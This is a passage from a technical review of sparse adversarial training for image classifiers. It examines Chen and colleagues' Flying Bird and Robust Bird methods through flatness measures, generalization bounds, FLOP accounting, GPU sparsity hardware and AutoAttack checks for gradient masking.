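| SynFlow | 50.56 | 48.75 | 14.10 |
| IGQ | 50.88 | 49.27 | 15.16 |

Uniform densities give the lowest robust accuracy at both checkpoints, 2.21 points below SNIP's each time. About 35 rounds of removing and regrowing weights evidently don't make up for poor initial densities. Chen and colleagues recommend SNIP's densities, but the evidence for preferring them to IGQ's is weak. SNIP leads by 0.42 points at the best checkpoint, which is less than the difference between two supposedly identical Flying Bird+ runs, and IGQ is slightly ahead at the final checkpoint.

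### Flat minima

At a flat minimum of the training loss, the loss stays low when the weights change slightly, while at a sharp one it rises steeply. Flatness could help generalization because the loss on new images is slightly different and reaches its minimum at different weights. Suppose a network has one weight w, its training loss is a·w², and its loss on new images is a·(w − 0.1)². Training sets w to 0, where the loss on new images is 0.01a. This loss is 0.01 at a flat minimum with a = 1, but 1 at a sharp minimum with a = 100.

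Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2021), in *Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima*, applied this idea to the loss on attacked images. Their average-case measure is the rise in that loss when the weights θ change by a random amount ν:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\nu}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}L(\theta+\nu,\,x+\delta,\,y)\Big]-\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)$$

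They average the result over test images, and a lower value means a flatter minimum. Their worst-case measure replaces the average over ν with a search for the most harmful change. Both measures limit the size of the change in each layer to a fixed fraction of the size of that layer's weights.

On CIFAR-10, minima became sharper as robust overfitting set in, so early stopping selects a flatter one. Training methods that produced more robust networks also generally found flatter minima, and the relationship was stronger for the average-case measure of flatness. These are correlations, but methods designed to find flat minima, such as the adversarial weight perturbation of Wu, Xia and Wang, also improve robustness.

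Chen and colleagues argue that sparsity works partly by producing flatter minima. They plot the loss around the final weights of ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 at 90% sparsity. They interpret the plots as showing that Flying Bird and Flying Bird+ reach much flatter minima than the dense network, random pruning, SNIP and Robust Bird, and take this as evidence that the two methods close robust generalization gaps.

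The measured gaps don't fit this account. At 90% sparsity, Flying Bird has a gap of 20.07 points, compared with 16.62 for Robust Bird, 16.20 for SNIP and 15.11 for random pruning, all of which supposedly have sharper minima. On CIFAR-10, Flying Bird's gap is wider than that of every static mask at 80%, 90% and 95% sparsity. The plots agree better with robust test accuracy, which is highest for Flying Bird and Flying Bird+ among the plotted networks. This is closer to what Stutz and colleagues found, since they compared flatness with the robust loss on test images, not with the gap. Flatness might therefore help explain why Flying Bird is accurate, but it doesn't explain why some sparse networks have narrower gaps than others.

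The flatness argument is even weaker for Robust Bird. Chen and colleagues plot a flatter loss surface for its subnetwork after standard training and describe it as a better starting point for adversarial training. But the plot is for 30% sparsity, while the main experiments use 80% to 95%. Robust Bird also resets the weights, so adversarial training doesn't start from the flat region in the plot. Stutz and colleagues also caution that flatness of the loss on clean images needn't correlate with robustness.

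Judging flatness by eye is unreliable. Stutz and colleagues found that smaller batches and the Adam optimizer each made a network more robust, even though its minimum looked less flat. Adversarial weight perturbation produced a loss surface that looked flat in random directions but very sharp in adversarial ones.

Numerical measures of flatness can also be misleading. The largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, measures the steepest curvature at a minimum. Stutz and colleagues found a value of 1,990 for one network. Scaling the weights up lowered it to 505 and scaling them down raised it to 7,936, but robustness stayed the same. This is expected if doubling the weights leaves the network's predictions unchanged, because the minimum becomes twice as wide and its curvature falls to a quarter. Stutz and colleagues avoid this problem by limiting the weight changes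 they use to measure flatness to a fraction of the size of each layer's weights.

He, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Sparse Double Descent*, point out that comparing flatness across sparsity levels may be unfair because pruning restricts training to a space with fewer dimensions. If every weight is equally sensitive and a test shifts each remaining weight by the same small amount, a network with a tenth of the weights shows about a tenth of the rise in loss, so it looks flatter simply because fewer weights move.

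To compare networks in the same space, He and colleagues trained sparse networks to convergence, restored the missing weights at zero and continued training all the weights at a low learning rate. The networks left their sparse solutions, overfitted heavily and ended in sharper minima than ordinary dense networks. The sparser the network had been, the sharper the minimum. This suggests that highly sparse solutions don't lie in flat regions of the dense loss surface. But the experiment used standard training on CIFAR-100 with 40% of the labels corrupted. Also, a solution can be flat along the weights it keeps while the surface slopes downwards along the missing ones. A better test for adversarial training would apply the average-case measure to masks with equal sparsity and equal layer densities.

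### What generalization bounds predict

Balda, Behboodi and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Risk Bounds for Neural Networks through Sparsity based Compression*, proved that networks with approximately sparse weights can have a smaller robust generalization gap. They start from the idea that if a trained network can be compressed, meaning a network from a small, finite set can replace it without changing its scores much, then few candidates could fit the training images by luck.

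They measure the sparsity of a list of weights w by how small a number s satisfies

$$\Big(\sum_i\sqrt{|w_i|}\Big)^2\le s\sum_i|w_i|$$

For the list (1, 1, 1, 1), this number is 16/4 = 4, and for (1, 0, 0, 0) it is 1. For (1, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01) it is 1.69/1.03, or about 1.64, so small weights add to it, but less than large ones do. A layer has two such numbers, s₁ for the weights that feed a single neuron and s₂ for how evenly the total weight is spread over the neurons.

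For a network with d layers and m training images, the theorem states that, with high probability,

$$R_{\text{test}}\le \hat R_{\text{train}}(\gamma)+\tilde O\!\left(\frac{2+\gamma-2\varepsilon}{\gamma-4\varepsilon}\;\sqrt{\frac{d}{m}}\;\sum_{j=1}^{d}\sqrt{s_1^{\,j}s_2^{\,j}}\right)$$

The left side is the robust test error of the compressed network. The first term on the right is the share of training images for which the trained network, under attack, does not score the correct class above every other class by more than a margin γ. The second term allows for imperfect generalization and shrinks as the layers become sparser. Õ omits constants and logarithmic factors.

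The theorem assumes fully connected layers with ReLU activations (which replace negative values with zero), input values between −1 and 1, and an attack size ε below γ/4. It also requires rescaling the layers so that the largest sum of absolute weights feeding any neuron is 1. ResNet-18 and VGG-16 are mostly convolutional, so the theorem doesn't cover them as stated. For the networks it does cover, it bounds the error of the compressed network instead of the trained one.

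By a rough calculation, the bound would be loose for a network with 18 layers and 45,000 training images, as in the CIFAR-10 experiments. The rescaling keeps every score between −1 and 1, so γ can't exceed 2 and the fraction containing it is at least 2. Even if s₁ and s₂ had their lowest possible value of 1 in every layer, the second term would be 2 × √(18/45,000) × 18, or about 0.72, before the hidden factors. If both were 2, it would be 1.44, and the bound would give no information because an error rate can't exceed 1. A ResNet-18 at 90% sparsity still has about 1.1 million weights.

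The bound allows a smaller gap for sparser weights, which agrees with the experiments. But it can't predict the size of the gap in Chen and colleagues' networks, or explain why one mask gives higher test accuracy than another. Its only experimental test used a three-layer network on MNIST, which Balda and colleagues trained first on clean images and then on attacked ones as well. Both the bound and the robust error fell once training included attacked images. Since the training method changed at the same time, the experiment doesn't show that sparsity caused the improvement.

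Wang and colleagues give a different kind of bound, on how large an attack must be to change the network's answer. If the correct class leads by g, and this lead can change by at most K per unit of change in the image, then any attack smaller than g/K must fail. They prove that K is at most a product of the sizes of the layers' weights, and conclude that sparser weights make a network more robust. But halving the final layer's weights halves g as well as K, so g/K stays the same. The theorem's conditions also rule out measuring a layer's size by its number of non-zero weights, although Wang and colleagues interpret it that way. The bound concerns robustness on a given image, so it doesn't address the difference in robustness between training and test images.

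### When pruning makes overfitting worse

Pruning can also increase overfitting. He et al. trained networks on images after deliberately making 20%, 40% or 80% of the labels wrong. They repeatedly removed a fifth of the remaining weights, reset the others to near their initial values and retrained. As sparsity rose, test accuracy fell, then rose, then fell again, a pattern they call sparse double descent.

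Test accuracy first falls around the sparsity at which a network can only just fit all its training labels, while training accuracy hardly changes. At higher sparsity, generally above 90%, the network can no longer memorise the wrong labels and test accuracy recovers. Beyond that, the network has too few weights to learn even the correct labels. He and colleagues found this pattern with magnitude, gradient-based and random pruning, repeating each experiment three to five times.

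They rarely saw it without wrong labels, and it was clear only at the end of training. With moderate pruning, the best test accuracy during training mostly rose and at most dipped slightly. This matters for robust overfitting, which is also a decline late in training.

One setting in Chen and colleagues' experiments has a similar pattern. On CIFAR-100 with VGG-16, the dense network's robust accuracy is 22.76% at the best checkpoint and 18.06% at the final one. The static masks compare as follows:

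| Mask | Best, 80% | Best, 90% | Final, 80% | Final, 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random pruning | 22.38 | 21.48 | 15.76 | 16.33 |
| OMP | 22.98 | 22.18 | 16.32 | 17.38 |
| SNIP | 23.34 | 22.92 | 17.83 | 20.30 |
| GraSP | 23.05 | 22.17 | 16.50 | 17.60 |
| SynFlow | 23.02 | 22.58 | 17.67 | 18.88 |
| IGQ | 23.60 | 22.55 | 17.44 | 18.56 |
| Robust Bird | 23.46 | 22.80 | 17.48 | 19.19 |

At the final checkpoint, all seven masks give lower accuracy than the dense network at 80% sparsity and recover some accuracy at 90%. The best checkpoint has no such dip, as in the experiments with wrong labels. However, several of the drops are small, and all seven comparisons rely on the same dense run. The match is also incomplete, because robust training accuracy at 80% sparsity is already 11 to 23 points below the dense network's, when it should have barely changed in the harmful phase. ResNet-18 has no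 comparable dip at these sparsities on either CIFAR dataset. Repeated runs at more sparsity levels, particularly below 80%, would show whether the effect occurs in adversarial training.

He et al. suggest that overfitting depends on how far the weights move from their initial values, since networks whose weights stay close tend to memorise less. On MNIST, this distance peaked where test accuracy was lowest. The peak was less distinct on the CIFAR datasets, possibly because rescaling the weights changes the distance without changing what the network computes. The same problem affects some measures of flatness.

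### Sparse training and image corruption

Dynamic sparsity can also improve robustness to non-adversarial corruptions such as noise, blur and altered contrast. In *Dynamic Sparse Training Versus Dense Training*, Wu, Xiao and colleagues (2024) trained networks on ordinary images and tested them on corrupted ones. With half the weights removed, a ResNet-34 trained with SET did better than its dense counterpart on 18 of 19 corruption types in CIFAR-100. They found similar gains with other algorithms, architectures and datasets, mostly at sparsities between 10% and 50%.

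The gains were largest for corruptions that add fine-grained noise. Wu and colleagues attribute them to implicit regularization, meaning that the training procedure itself, rather than an explicit penalty, limits what the network learns. In their analysis, changing the mask leads the network to rely more on low-frequency features, such as broad shapes, and less on fine detail.

The study involves neither adversarial training nor attacks, so it doesn't show that the same mechanism narrows the robust generalization gap. A PGD attack depends on the network, unlike random noise. The useful range of sparsity also seems to differ. At 40% sparsity, Flying Bird's final robust accuracy on CIFAR-100 was only 0.18 points higher than the dense network's, and its larger gains came at 80% and 90%.

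## Training and inference cost: what the FLOP savings mean

Chen and colleagues claim that sparse training both narrows the robust generalization gap and needs far less computation. They measure computation in floating-point operations (FLOPs), the additions and multiplications a network performs. They report that on CIFAR-10 at 80% sparsity, Flying Bird saves 69% of the training FLOPs and Flying Bird+ saves 84%. These savings are largely theoretical, because an ordinary GPU takes as long to multiply by zero as by any other number.

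### The cost of one training step

A forward pass runs a batch of images through the network. A backward pass takes about twice as many FLOPs, because each layer needs one product to compute the gradient of its input and another for the gradient of its weights. Standard training does one forward and one backward pass per batch, so each batch takes about as many FLOPs as three forward passes.

Every PGD step also needs a forward and a backward pass, to find out how the loss changes with the pixels. With K attack steps followed by one weight update, the cost per batch in forward passes is

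$$C = 3K + 3$$

Ten steps give 33 forward passes, 11 times the cost of standard training.

Chen and colleagues' figures follow this rule exactly. Training for 200 epochs on 45,000 images takes 33 × 45,000 × 200 = 297 million single-image forward passes. Dividing their training FLOPs for the dense ResNet-18 by its inference FLOPs gives the same number. For Tiny-ImageNet, the same division gives 594 million, which matches 90,000 training images.

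If a mask leaves a share f of the computation in a forward pass, it leaves the same share of both products in the backward pass, so the whole run takes f times as much computation as a dense run. This assumes that the hardware skips every removed weight.

The count leaves out the attacks on validation images that Chen and colleagues need to choose the best checkpoint. A ten-step attack on 5,000 validation images after every epoch would add about 10% to the compute of both dense and sparse runs. The count also somewhat overstates the compute for the training attack, which needs gradients with respect to the image but not the weights. Code that skips the weight gradients during the attack needs compute equivalent to only 23 forward passes per batch. Neither correction changes the ratio between a sparse and a dense run.

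Shortening the attack saves computation without removing any weights. Fast AT, which uses one attack step, needs six forward passes per batch, 82% fewer than ten-step PGD. Flying Bird saves as much at 90% sparsity. Chen and colleagues point out that the two methods can be combined, which in theory would multiply the savings, but they don't report accuracy for such a combination.

### Why removing 80% of the weights saves only 69%

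Early weights cost more computation than late ones because the network applies them at more positions. In a ResNet-18 for CIFAR images, there are 32 × 32 positions in the first stage and 4 × 4 in the last, so a weight in the first stage costs 64 times as much as one in the last. The next table gives each stage's share of the weights and of the computation, calculated from the standard architecture. The densities in the fourth column are invented, but they leave 20% of the weights overall:

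| Stage | Share of weights | Share of computation | Density (example) | Computation left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, with the input layer | 1.3% | 27.5% | 45% | 12.4% |
| 2 | 4.7% | 24.2% | 33% | 8.0% |
| 3 | 18.8% | 24.2% | 27% | 6.5% |
| 4, with the output layer | 75.2% | 24.2% | 17% | 4.1% |
| Whole network | 100% | 100% | 20% | 31.0% |

Flying Bird at 80% sparsity also leaves 31% of the computation, so it too must keep a larger share of the weights in the compute-heavy early layers, though its densities may differ from those in the example. Random pruning leaves 20%, so part of Flying Bird's accuracy advantage over it comes with more computation.

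### Training cost by method

The following figures are for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, in units of 10¹⁷ FLOPs:

| Method | Training, 80% | Share of dense | Training, 90% | Share of dense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 772.41 | 100% | 772.41 | 100% |
| OMP | 966.63 | 125% | 877.76 | 114% |
| Random pruning | 154.40 | 20% | 77.16 | 10% |
| SNIP | 241.85 | 31% | 154.35 | 20% |
| SynFlow | 256.09 | 33% | 156.74 | 20% |
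| Robust Bird | 209.54 | 27% | 133.42 | 17% |
| Flying Bird | 239.38 | 31% | 141.10 | 18% |
| Flying Bird+ | 120.04 | 16% | 66.67 | 9% |

OMP uses more compute than dense training because it must complete a dense adversarial run before pruning. Chen and colleagues claim that Robust Bird saves 78% to 85% of training FLOPs relative to OMP. Relative to dense training, it saves 73% at 80% sparsity and 83% at 90% sparsity.

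Robust Bird's total includes the search for its mask. Subtracting the sparse run leaves 17.56 units at either sparsity, or 2.3% of a dense run. That is exactly the compute for 50 epochs of standard training, more than the "few epochs" that Chen and colleagues describe. Perhaps they counted a fixed budget for the search, or the masks took longer to settle than described. Either way, the search takes little compute, because an epoch of standard training uses an eleventh as much as an adversarial one.

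Flying Bird's rewiring costs almost nothing, because it needs gradients for the missing weights only at its rare mask updates.

These percentages are relative to a dense run of 200 epochs, which few people would need. Robust test accuracy peaks soon after epoch 100, and stopping the dense run there would take little more than half the computation. A sparse run could stop early too, so the percentages might stay similar, but the absolute saving would be much smaller.

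### Errors in the reported savings

The FLOP figures for Flying Bird+ have a problem that affects the headline claim. Training takes 297 million times as many FLOPs as inference, the same ratio as for networks with constant sparsity. But Flying Bird+ starts with as many weights as Flying Bird and loses more of them during training, so its average training step should take more FLOPs than a step with the finished network.

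Chen and colleagues probably calculated training compute by multiplying the finished network's compute per pass by the number of passes. If so, the true training compute at the 80% label is between the reported 120.04 units and Flying Bird's 239.38, a saving of between 69% and 84%. At the 90% label, the saving is between 82% and 91%. But the training and inference figures might both come from an average over the run. In that case, the reported training saving would be correct, and the finished network would need less compute than reported.

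There are two further, less important errors. The abstract gives a training saving of 87.83% for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, but the corresponding table lists 100.90 units against 772.41, a saving of 86.94%. The 87.83% figure matches the result for VGG-16, although the same sentence correctly cites ResNet-18's 34.44-point reduction in the gap. The text also states that Flying Bird+ saves up to 93.36% of the inference FLOPs on CIFAR-10, but the table implies 91.37%.

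The absolute figures also look wrong. Chen and colleagues list 260 billion FLOPs for running one CIFAR-10 image through the dense ResNet-18. Adding up the layers gives about 0.56 billion multiplications and as many additions, or 1.1 billion FLOPs. Only the ratios between networks are safe to use, and they make sense for random pruning, where computation falls in proportion to the number of weights.

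### Accuracy at equal computation

A fair test of sparsity also compares networks that need the same computation, whatever their number of weights. Chen and colleagues' tables contain two such groups on CIFAR-10:

| Network | Inference (10⁹ FLOPs) | Robust, best | Robust, final | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flying Bird+, 90% | 22.45 | 50.88 | 49.27 | 15.16 |
| Small dense, 80% | 23.41 | 49.04 | 44.18 | 21.68 |
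| Random pruning, 90% | 25.98 | 47.09 | 44.97 | 15.11 |
| SNIP, 90% | 51.97 | 49.49 | 47.85 | 16.20 |
| Random pruning, 80% | 51.99 | 49.32 | 43.97 | 25.70 |
| SynFlow, 90% | 52.77 | 50.08 | 48.02 | 14.68 |

Flying Bird+ beats the small dense network in robust accuracy by 1.84 points at the best checkpoint and 5.09 at the final one. Its standard accuracy at the best checkpoint is also 3.31 points higher. These results are good evidence that a well-chosen sparse network makes better use of inference FLOPs than a narrow dense one. They are weaker evidence that it makes better use of training FLOPs, because Flying Bird+ may have needed up to twice as much computation to train.

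Sparsity isn't always the better use of FLOPs. Random pruning at 90% sparsity takes slightly more computation than the small dense network and is 1.95 points less accurate at the best checkpoint.

SNIP at 90% sparsity and random pruning at 80% need almost the same computation, and their best robust accuracies are close. But SNIP keeps half as many weights, its robust generalization gap is 9.5 points narrower, and its final robust accuracy is 3.88 points higher. At least in this pair, overfitting depends more on the number and placement of weights than on the amount of computation.

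### Why scattered zeros rarely save time

Training with a mask usually means setting the removed weights to zero and running the ordinary dense code, which still performs every multiplication and so saves no time. To skip the zeros, a program must store the remaining weights in a compressed list with their positions.

Albakri (2025) explains why such lists slow GPUs down in *A Novel Compiler Transformation for Fast Sparse Matrix Multiplication in GPUs*. In a dense multiplication, the compiler can determine in advance which numbers each step needs, so the program can load them in blocks and reuse them. In a sparse multiplication, the program must look up each weight's position and then fetch the matching input from wherever it is in memory. The work is also uneven, because some rows keep many more weights than others.

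Slower sparse multiplication can easily outweigh the savings from doing fewer multiplications. Flying Bird at 80% sparsity needs 31% of the dense network's multiplications. If a sparse program performs them at a fifth of the dense rate, the sparse network takes 0.31/0.2 = 1.55 times as long as the dense one. It is faster only if the sparse program exceeds 31% of the dense rate.

Specialised code can multiply sparse matrices faster than standard libraries. Albakri's method sorts the columns of a sparse matrix by which weights they keep, so that one loaded input can be used in several multiplications. On an NVIDIA A100, it was on average 1.84 times as fast as cuBLAS, NVIDIA's dense library, and 2.27 times as fast as cuSPARSE, its sparse one. If both averages cover the same matrices, cuSPARSE took about 23% longer than cuBLAS, even though cuBLAS also multiplies the zeros.

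Albakri's result doesn't show that sparse adversarial training would be faster, because these tests used inputs with only 32 to 128 columns. Training uses much larger inputs. When a GPU computes a convolution as a matrix product, each position of each image is a column, so a batch of 128 CIFAR images has 131,072 columns in the first stage of ResNet-18 and 2,048 in the last.

Scattered zeros save storage, which matters on a small device even if the network runs no faster. With 32-bit weights and one extra bit per position to record the mask, a network at 90% sparsity takes up about 13% of the dense network's space.

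### Zeros in a regular pattern

Recent NVIDIA GPUs have circuits that skip zeros, but as *RT-Lynx* (2026) explains, these work with only a few fixed patterns of zeros. The most common is 2:4 sparsity, which allows at most two nonzero weights in every group of four. The GPU stores the two values with a short index for each and uses the indices to select the matching inputs. The survey *Sparse Computations in Deep Learning Inference* (2025) reports a speedup of nearly twofold.

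A mask with 80% sparsity already almost fits this pattern. If it keeps each weight independently with 20% probability, only 2.7% of the groups have more than two remaining weights, and removing the excess eliminates less than 4% of the remaining weights. Layers that keep more weights are harder to adapt. At 45% density, as in the first stage of the example above, 24% of the groups have more than two remaining weights.

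The greater loss is in speed. The GPU processes two positions in every group even if both weights are zero, so the speedup is at most twofold. With equal layer densities, the theoretical speedup is fivefold at 80% sparsity and tenfold at 90%.

Measured speedups are often lower still. On square matrices of 16-bit numbers, *SlideSparse* (2026) reports these speeds for 2:4 sparsity on an NVIDIA B200, relative to dense multiplication:

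| Matrix size | 64 | 512 | 1,024 | 2,048 | 4,096 | 16,384 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relative speed | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.86 | 1.27 | 1.62 | 1.63 |

*SpenseGPT* (2026) finds the same dependence on size with the weight matrices of a large language model. The speedup approaches 2x for large inputs, but small inputs sometimes run slower. This suggests a smaller speedup for a ResNet-18, whose layers have only 64 to 512 output channels, although a large batch makes the other dimension of the matrix product very large.

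*Mind the Approximation* (2026) ran the closest test to image classification, applying 2:4 sparsity to DeiT-B, a vision transformer. The sparse model processed images at 0.8 times the dense model's speed on an A100 and at half its speed on the newer H100. The paper's explanation is that the GPUs' sparsity circuits suit the large layers of language models. Although vision transformers aren't convolutional networks, the same explanation applies to small convolutional networks.

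There is now less reason to use 2:4 sparsity, even for language models. In *Is 2:4 Sparsity Still Worth It?*, Qin (2026) compared its speed on three types of GPU with that of a simpler alternative, storing numbers with fewer bits. Sparse multiplication with 16-bit numbers ran at only 0.74 to 0.89 times the speed of dense multiplication with 8-bit numbers. Adding sparsity to 8-bit multiplication made it 1.33 to 1.65 times as fast, but accuracy then depended on long retraining. vLLM and LLM Compressor, two widely used open-source tools for running compressed language models, dropped 2:4 support in 2026 because few people used it.

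Training is harder to speed up than inference. The hardware needs each group of four weights to lie along the dimension over which it sums. The backward pass multiplies by the transposed weights, so the groups no longer lie along that dimension, as *Compression Trinity* (2026) points out. Adversarial training with ten PGD steps needs 11 forward and 11 backward passes per batch, or 33 units of time if a forward pass takes one unit and a backward pass takes two. If 2:4 sparsity halved the time of the forward passes and nothing else, it would save 5.5 units, or 17%. In 2021, Itay Hubara and colleagues proposed masks that keep the pattern after transposition, but these restrict the choice of weights further.

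### Removing whole parts of a language model

Structured pruning avoids the problem by removing entire channels, neurons or attention heads (the units a language model uses to relate words to one another). This leaves a smaller dense network, which any GPU runs faster. *Efficient Adversarial Training with Robust Early-Bird Tickets* (Xi, Zheng and colleagues, 2022) combined structured pruning with an early-bird search in BERT, a language model with 110 million parameters.

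Xi and colleagues' method, EarlyRobust, trains BERT adversarially while learning an importance coefficient for every attention head and neuron. A penalty pushes these coefficients towards zero. Every 0.05 epochs, the algorithm compares the current mask with the previous one, and it stops after five small differences in a row. This typically takes 0.15 to 0.3 epochs. The method then removes a sixth of the heads and 20% to 40% of the neurons, resets the rest to their pre-trained values and trains for ten epochs on ordinary text.

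The speedups below are measured GPU times relative to PGD training, averaged over five runs and including the search. Robust accuracy is under TextFooler, an attack that replaces important words with synonyms:

| Dataset | Speedup, ordinary training | Speedup, EarlyRobust | Robust, ordinary | Robust, PGD | Robust, EarlyRobust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 9.4× | 12.6× | 11.8 | 30.2 | 63.8 |
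| SST-2 | 10.1× | 13.7× | 17.9 | 18.1 | 28.8 |
| AG News | 6.8× | 7.0× | 28.6 | 36.8 | 41.0 |

Most of the speedup comes from leaving out the attack after the search, since ordinary training of the full model is already 6.8 to 10.1 times as fast as PGD training. The smaller network adds a factor of about 1.35 on two datasets and almost nothing on AG News. The robustness gains are more surprising and depend on the adversarial search. Without the adversarial loss, robust accuracy on IMDB was 6.4%, about the same as with random pruning.

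Image networks probably can't rely on ordinary training in the same way. In Lei and colleagues' experiments on CIFAR-10, sparse VGG-16 networks had 0.0% robust accuracy after ordinary training. BERT also tolerates much less pruning than Chen and colleagues' networks. Xi and colleagues found that its robustness falls sharply when they prune too much, so the method reduces its size only modestly.

### Noisier gradients and the number of epochs

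Total training compute depends on the number of epochs as well as the FLOPs per epoch. Lei and colleagues argue that the noisy gradients of sparse networks slow convergence, so these networks may need more epochs to reach a given accuracy. At 80% sparsity, Flying Bird could train for 3.2 times as many epochs as a dense network before using the same number of theoretical FLOPs. On a GPU that can't exploit the zeros, however, a sparse epoch is no faster than a dense one, so any extra epochs make training take longer than the dense run.

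Chen and colleagues' sparse networks peaked before training ended, so there is no sign that they needed longer. Too little training may be a more serious problem at 99% sparsity, where Lei and colleagues ran many of their tests.

Their remedy, AGENT, corrects each batch gradient with an older one. Once per epoch, it stores the weights and their average gradient g̃ over the whole training set. For every later batch, it computes the gradient with both the current weights and the stored ones, and updates the network with

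$$\hat g = g_{\text{new}} - c\,(g_{\text{old}} - \tilde g)$$

The bracket estimates how unusual the batch is. If the two batch gradients have equal variance and a correlation of ρ, the variance of the result is 1 + c² − 2cρ times the original. An older method fixes c at 1, which cuts the variance to a fifth when ρ is 0.9 but raises it by 40% when ρ is 0.3. AGENT estimates the best c from the losses, then multiplies it by 0.1 as a safety margin because attacked images bias the correction. The estimate is at most 1, so the scaled c is at most 0.1, and the variance can fall by at most 19% when the two gradients have equal variance.

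Lei and colleagues added AGENT to Özdenizci and Legenstein's connectivity sampling and trained VGG-16 adversarially on CIFAR-10. At 90% sparsity, robust accuracy after 70 epochs was 45.2% with AGENT and 37.8% without it. AGENT did worse after 140 epochs (43.8% against 46.5%) and slightly better after 200 (44.6% against 43.3%), so it helped most when training was short. Both networks in each comparison were sparse, so these results don't show how many more epochs a sparse network needs than a dense one.

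AGENT needed up to 52.1% fewer epochs to reach the same accuracy, but each epoch takes more computation. With a ten-step attack, the extra gradients raise the computation per image from 33 to about 39 forward passes, so 52.1% fewer epochs would reduce total computation by about 43%. In standard training, the computation per image rises from three passes to nine, so the same reduction in epochs would still increase total computation by about 44%. Lei and colleagues acknowledge the additional FLOPs and suggest computing the two gradients in parallel, which would shorten the run without reducing computation.

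## Tests with stronger attacks and by independent groups

Most of the robust accuracies so far come from tests with PGD, which can miss adversarial examples. A stronger attack lowers every figure and can also change the ranking if PGD fails more often on sparse networks than on dense ones. Chen and colleagues ran AutoAttack on some of their own networks. Piras and colleagues later trained networks with both Robust Bird and Flying Bird and also tested them with AutoAttack.

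### Gradient masking

PGD relies on the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels. Gradient masking occurs when this gradient doesn't help an attacker find adversarial examples that exist within the perturbation bound.

Suppose a network with two classes scores the correct class 5 points above the other, and a change within the bound could lower this lead by 8 points, so an attack should succeed. For a lead of z, the usual loss is log(1 + e^(−z)), and its slope with respect to z is −1/(1 + e^z), or about −0.0067 here. Multiplying all the network's scores by 100 leaves every prediction the same, and the same change to the image still reverses the answer, because it lowers a lead of 500 by 800. But the slope is now about −e^(−500), which a computer using 32-bit numbers rounds to zero. PGD moves each pixel by the sign of its gradient, and the sign of zero is zero, so the attack leaves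 the image unchanged and the network appears robust when it isn't.

PGD can also fail for simpler reasons, such as too few steps or a step size that doesn't suit the network. AutoAttack reduces these risks by running four attacks and counting an image as robust only if all of them fail. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size and use different losses. Another, Square Attack, uses no gradients.

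Piras and colleagues surveyed 26 pruning methods and counted 17 whose developers tested them mainly with PGD, though a few of these predate AutoAttack. In three cases, the attack had fewer than ten steps.

### The Birds under AutoAttack

Chen and colleagues ran AutoAttack on ResNet-18 networks at 80% sparsity. The last two columns show how far each accuracy falls below the PGD result for the same kind of network:

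| Dataset | Network | Best | Final | Gap | Drop from PGD, best | Drop from PGD, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Dense | 47.41 | 41.59 | 35.30 | 3.69 | 2.02 |
| CIFAR-10 | Robust Bird | 45.90 | 42.45 | 21.58 | 4.28 | 3.65 |
| CIFAR-10 | Flying Bird | 47.55 | 43.57 | 26.55 | 4.07 | 2.80 |
| CIFAR-10 | Flying Bird+ | 47.06 | 44.09 | 21.73 | 4.64 | 3.42 |
| CIFAR-100 | Dense | 23.16 | 17.68 | 49.73 | 3.77 | 1.94 |
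| CIFAR-100 | Robust Bird | 21.29 | 18.00 | 21.72 | 4.25 | 2.82 |
| CIFAR-100 | Flying Bird | 22.74 | 19.44 | 25.18 | 3.90 | 2.56 |
| CIFAR-100 | Flying Bird+ | 22.90 | 20.31 | 19.05 | 3.76 | 3.06 |

No network's accuracy collapses, so severe gradient masking is unlikely. But at the final checkpoint, every sparse network loses more accuracy than the dense one, so the gains from sparsity shrink. Robust Bird's advantage over the dense network falls from 2.49 points to 0.86 on CIFAR-10 and from 1.20 to 0.32 on CIFAR-100. Flying Bird and Flying Bird+ keep about two thirds to three quarters of their advantage.

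Under AutoAttack, the sparse networks have little or no advantage over the dense network at the best checkpoint. Flying Bird is 0.14 points ahead on CIFAR-10 and 0.42 behind on CIFAR-100. Flying Bird+ is 0.35 points behind on CIFAR-10, although it led by 0.60 under PGD, the largest gain in robust accuracy that Chen and colleagues claim in their introduction. Robust Bird is 1.51 points behind on CIFAR-10 and 1.87 behind on CIFAR-100.

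The robust generalization gap still narrows under AutoAttack, by 8.75 to 13.72 points on CIFAR-10 and 24.55 to 30.68 points on CIFAR-100. If these gaps also apply to the final checkpoint, lower training accuracy accounts for even more of the narrowing than it does under PGD, including 27.69 of the 28.01 points for Robust Bird on CIFAR-100.

### Two weaker tests

Chen and colleagues also used CW, an attack that Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner proposed in 2017. They described it as an improved attack like AutoAttack, but it appears to have been weaker than PGD in their tests. The best dense checkpoint on CIFAR-10 kept 75.76% accuracy under CW, compared with 51.10% under PGD and 81.15% on clean images.

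The settings probably explain this. CW searches for a change that is both small and effective, and a constant c sets how much weight effectiveness gets. An attacker normally tries several values of c, but Chen and colleagues tried only 0.1, which may favour changes too small to fool the network. With this setting, the sparse networks lead the dense network by 6 to 8 points at the final checkpoint on both datasets. At the best checkpoint, they range from 2.53 points behind it to 0.40 ahead.

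Their other check uses transferred attacks, in which adversarial images made for one network are tested on another. These images don't depend on the tested network's gradients, so if that network were only masking its gradients, they might fool it more often than a direct PGD attack does.

On both datasets, adversarial images made for another network lowered the accuracy of the dense and sparse networks by only 1.0 to 1.9 points compared with clean images. Chen and colleagues conclude that this rules out gradient masking. The strength of this evidence depends on whether the other network was robust. They call it non-robust in the table's caption but robust in the text, where they describe it as a ResNet-50 trained with ten-step PGD. Attacks made for a robust network usually transfer to other robust networks much better than this, so the caption is probably right. If so, the transferred images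 were a weak attack that would expose only extreme masking.

Accuracy in this test also largely follows accuracy on clean images. At the best checkpoint on CIFAR-10, the dense network scored 79.68%, and the sparse ones scored between 77.33% and 79.47%. On CIFAR-100, Flying Bird (51.80%) and Flying Bird+ (50.72%) scored higher than the dense network (50.51%), but they led by about as much on clean images. The AutoAttack results are therefore better evidence that the sparse networks' robustness is real, and a better measure of its size.

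### An independent benchmark

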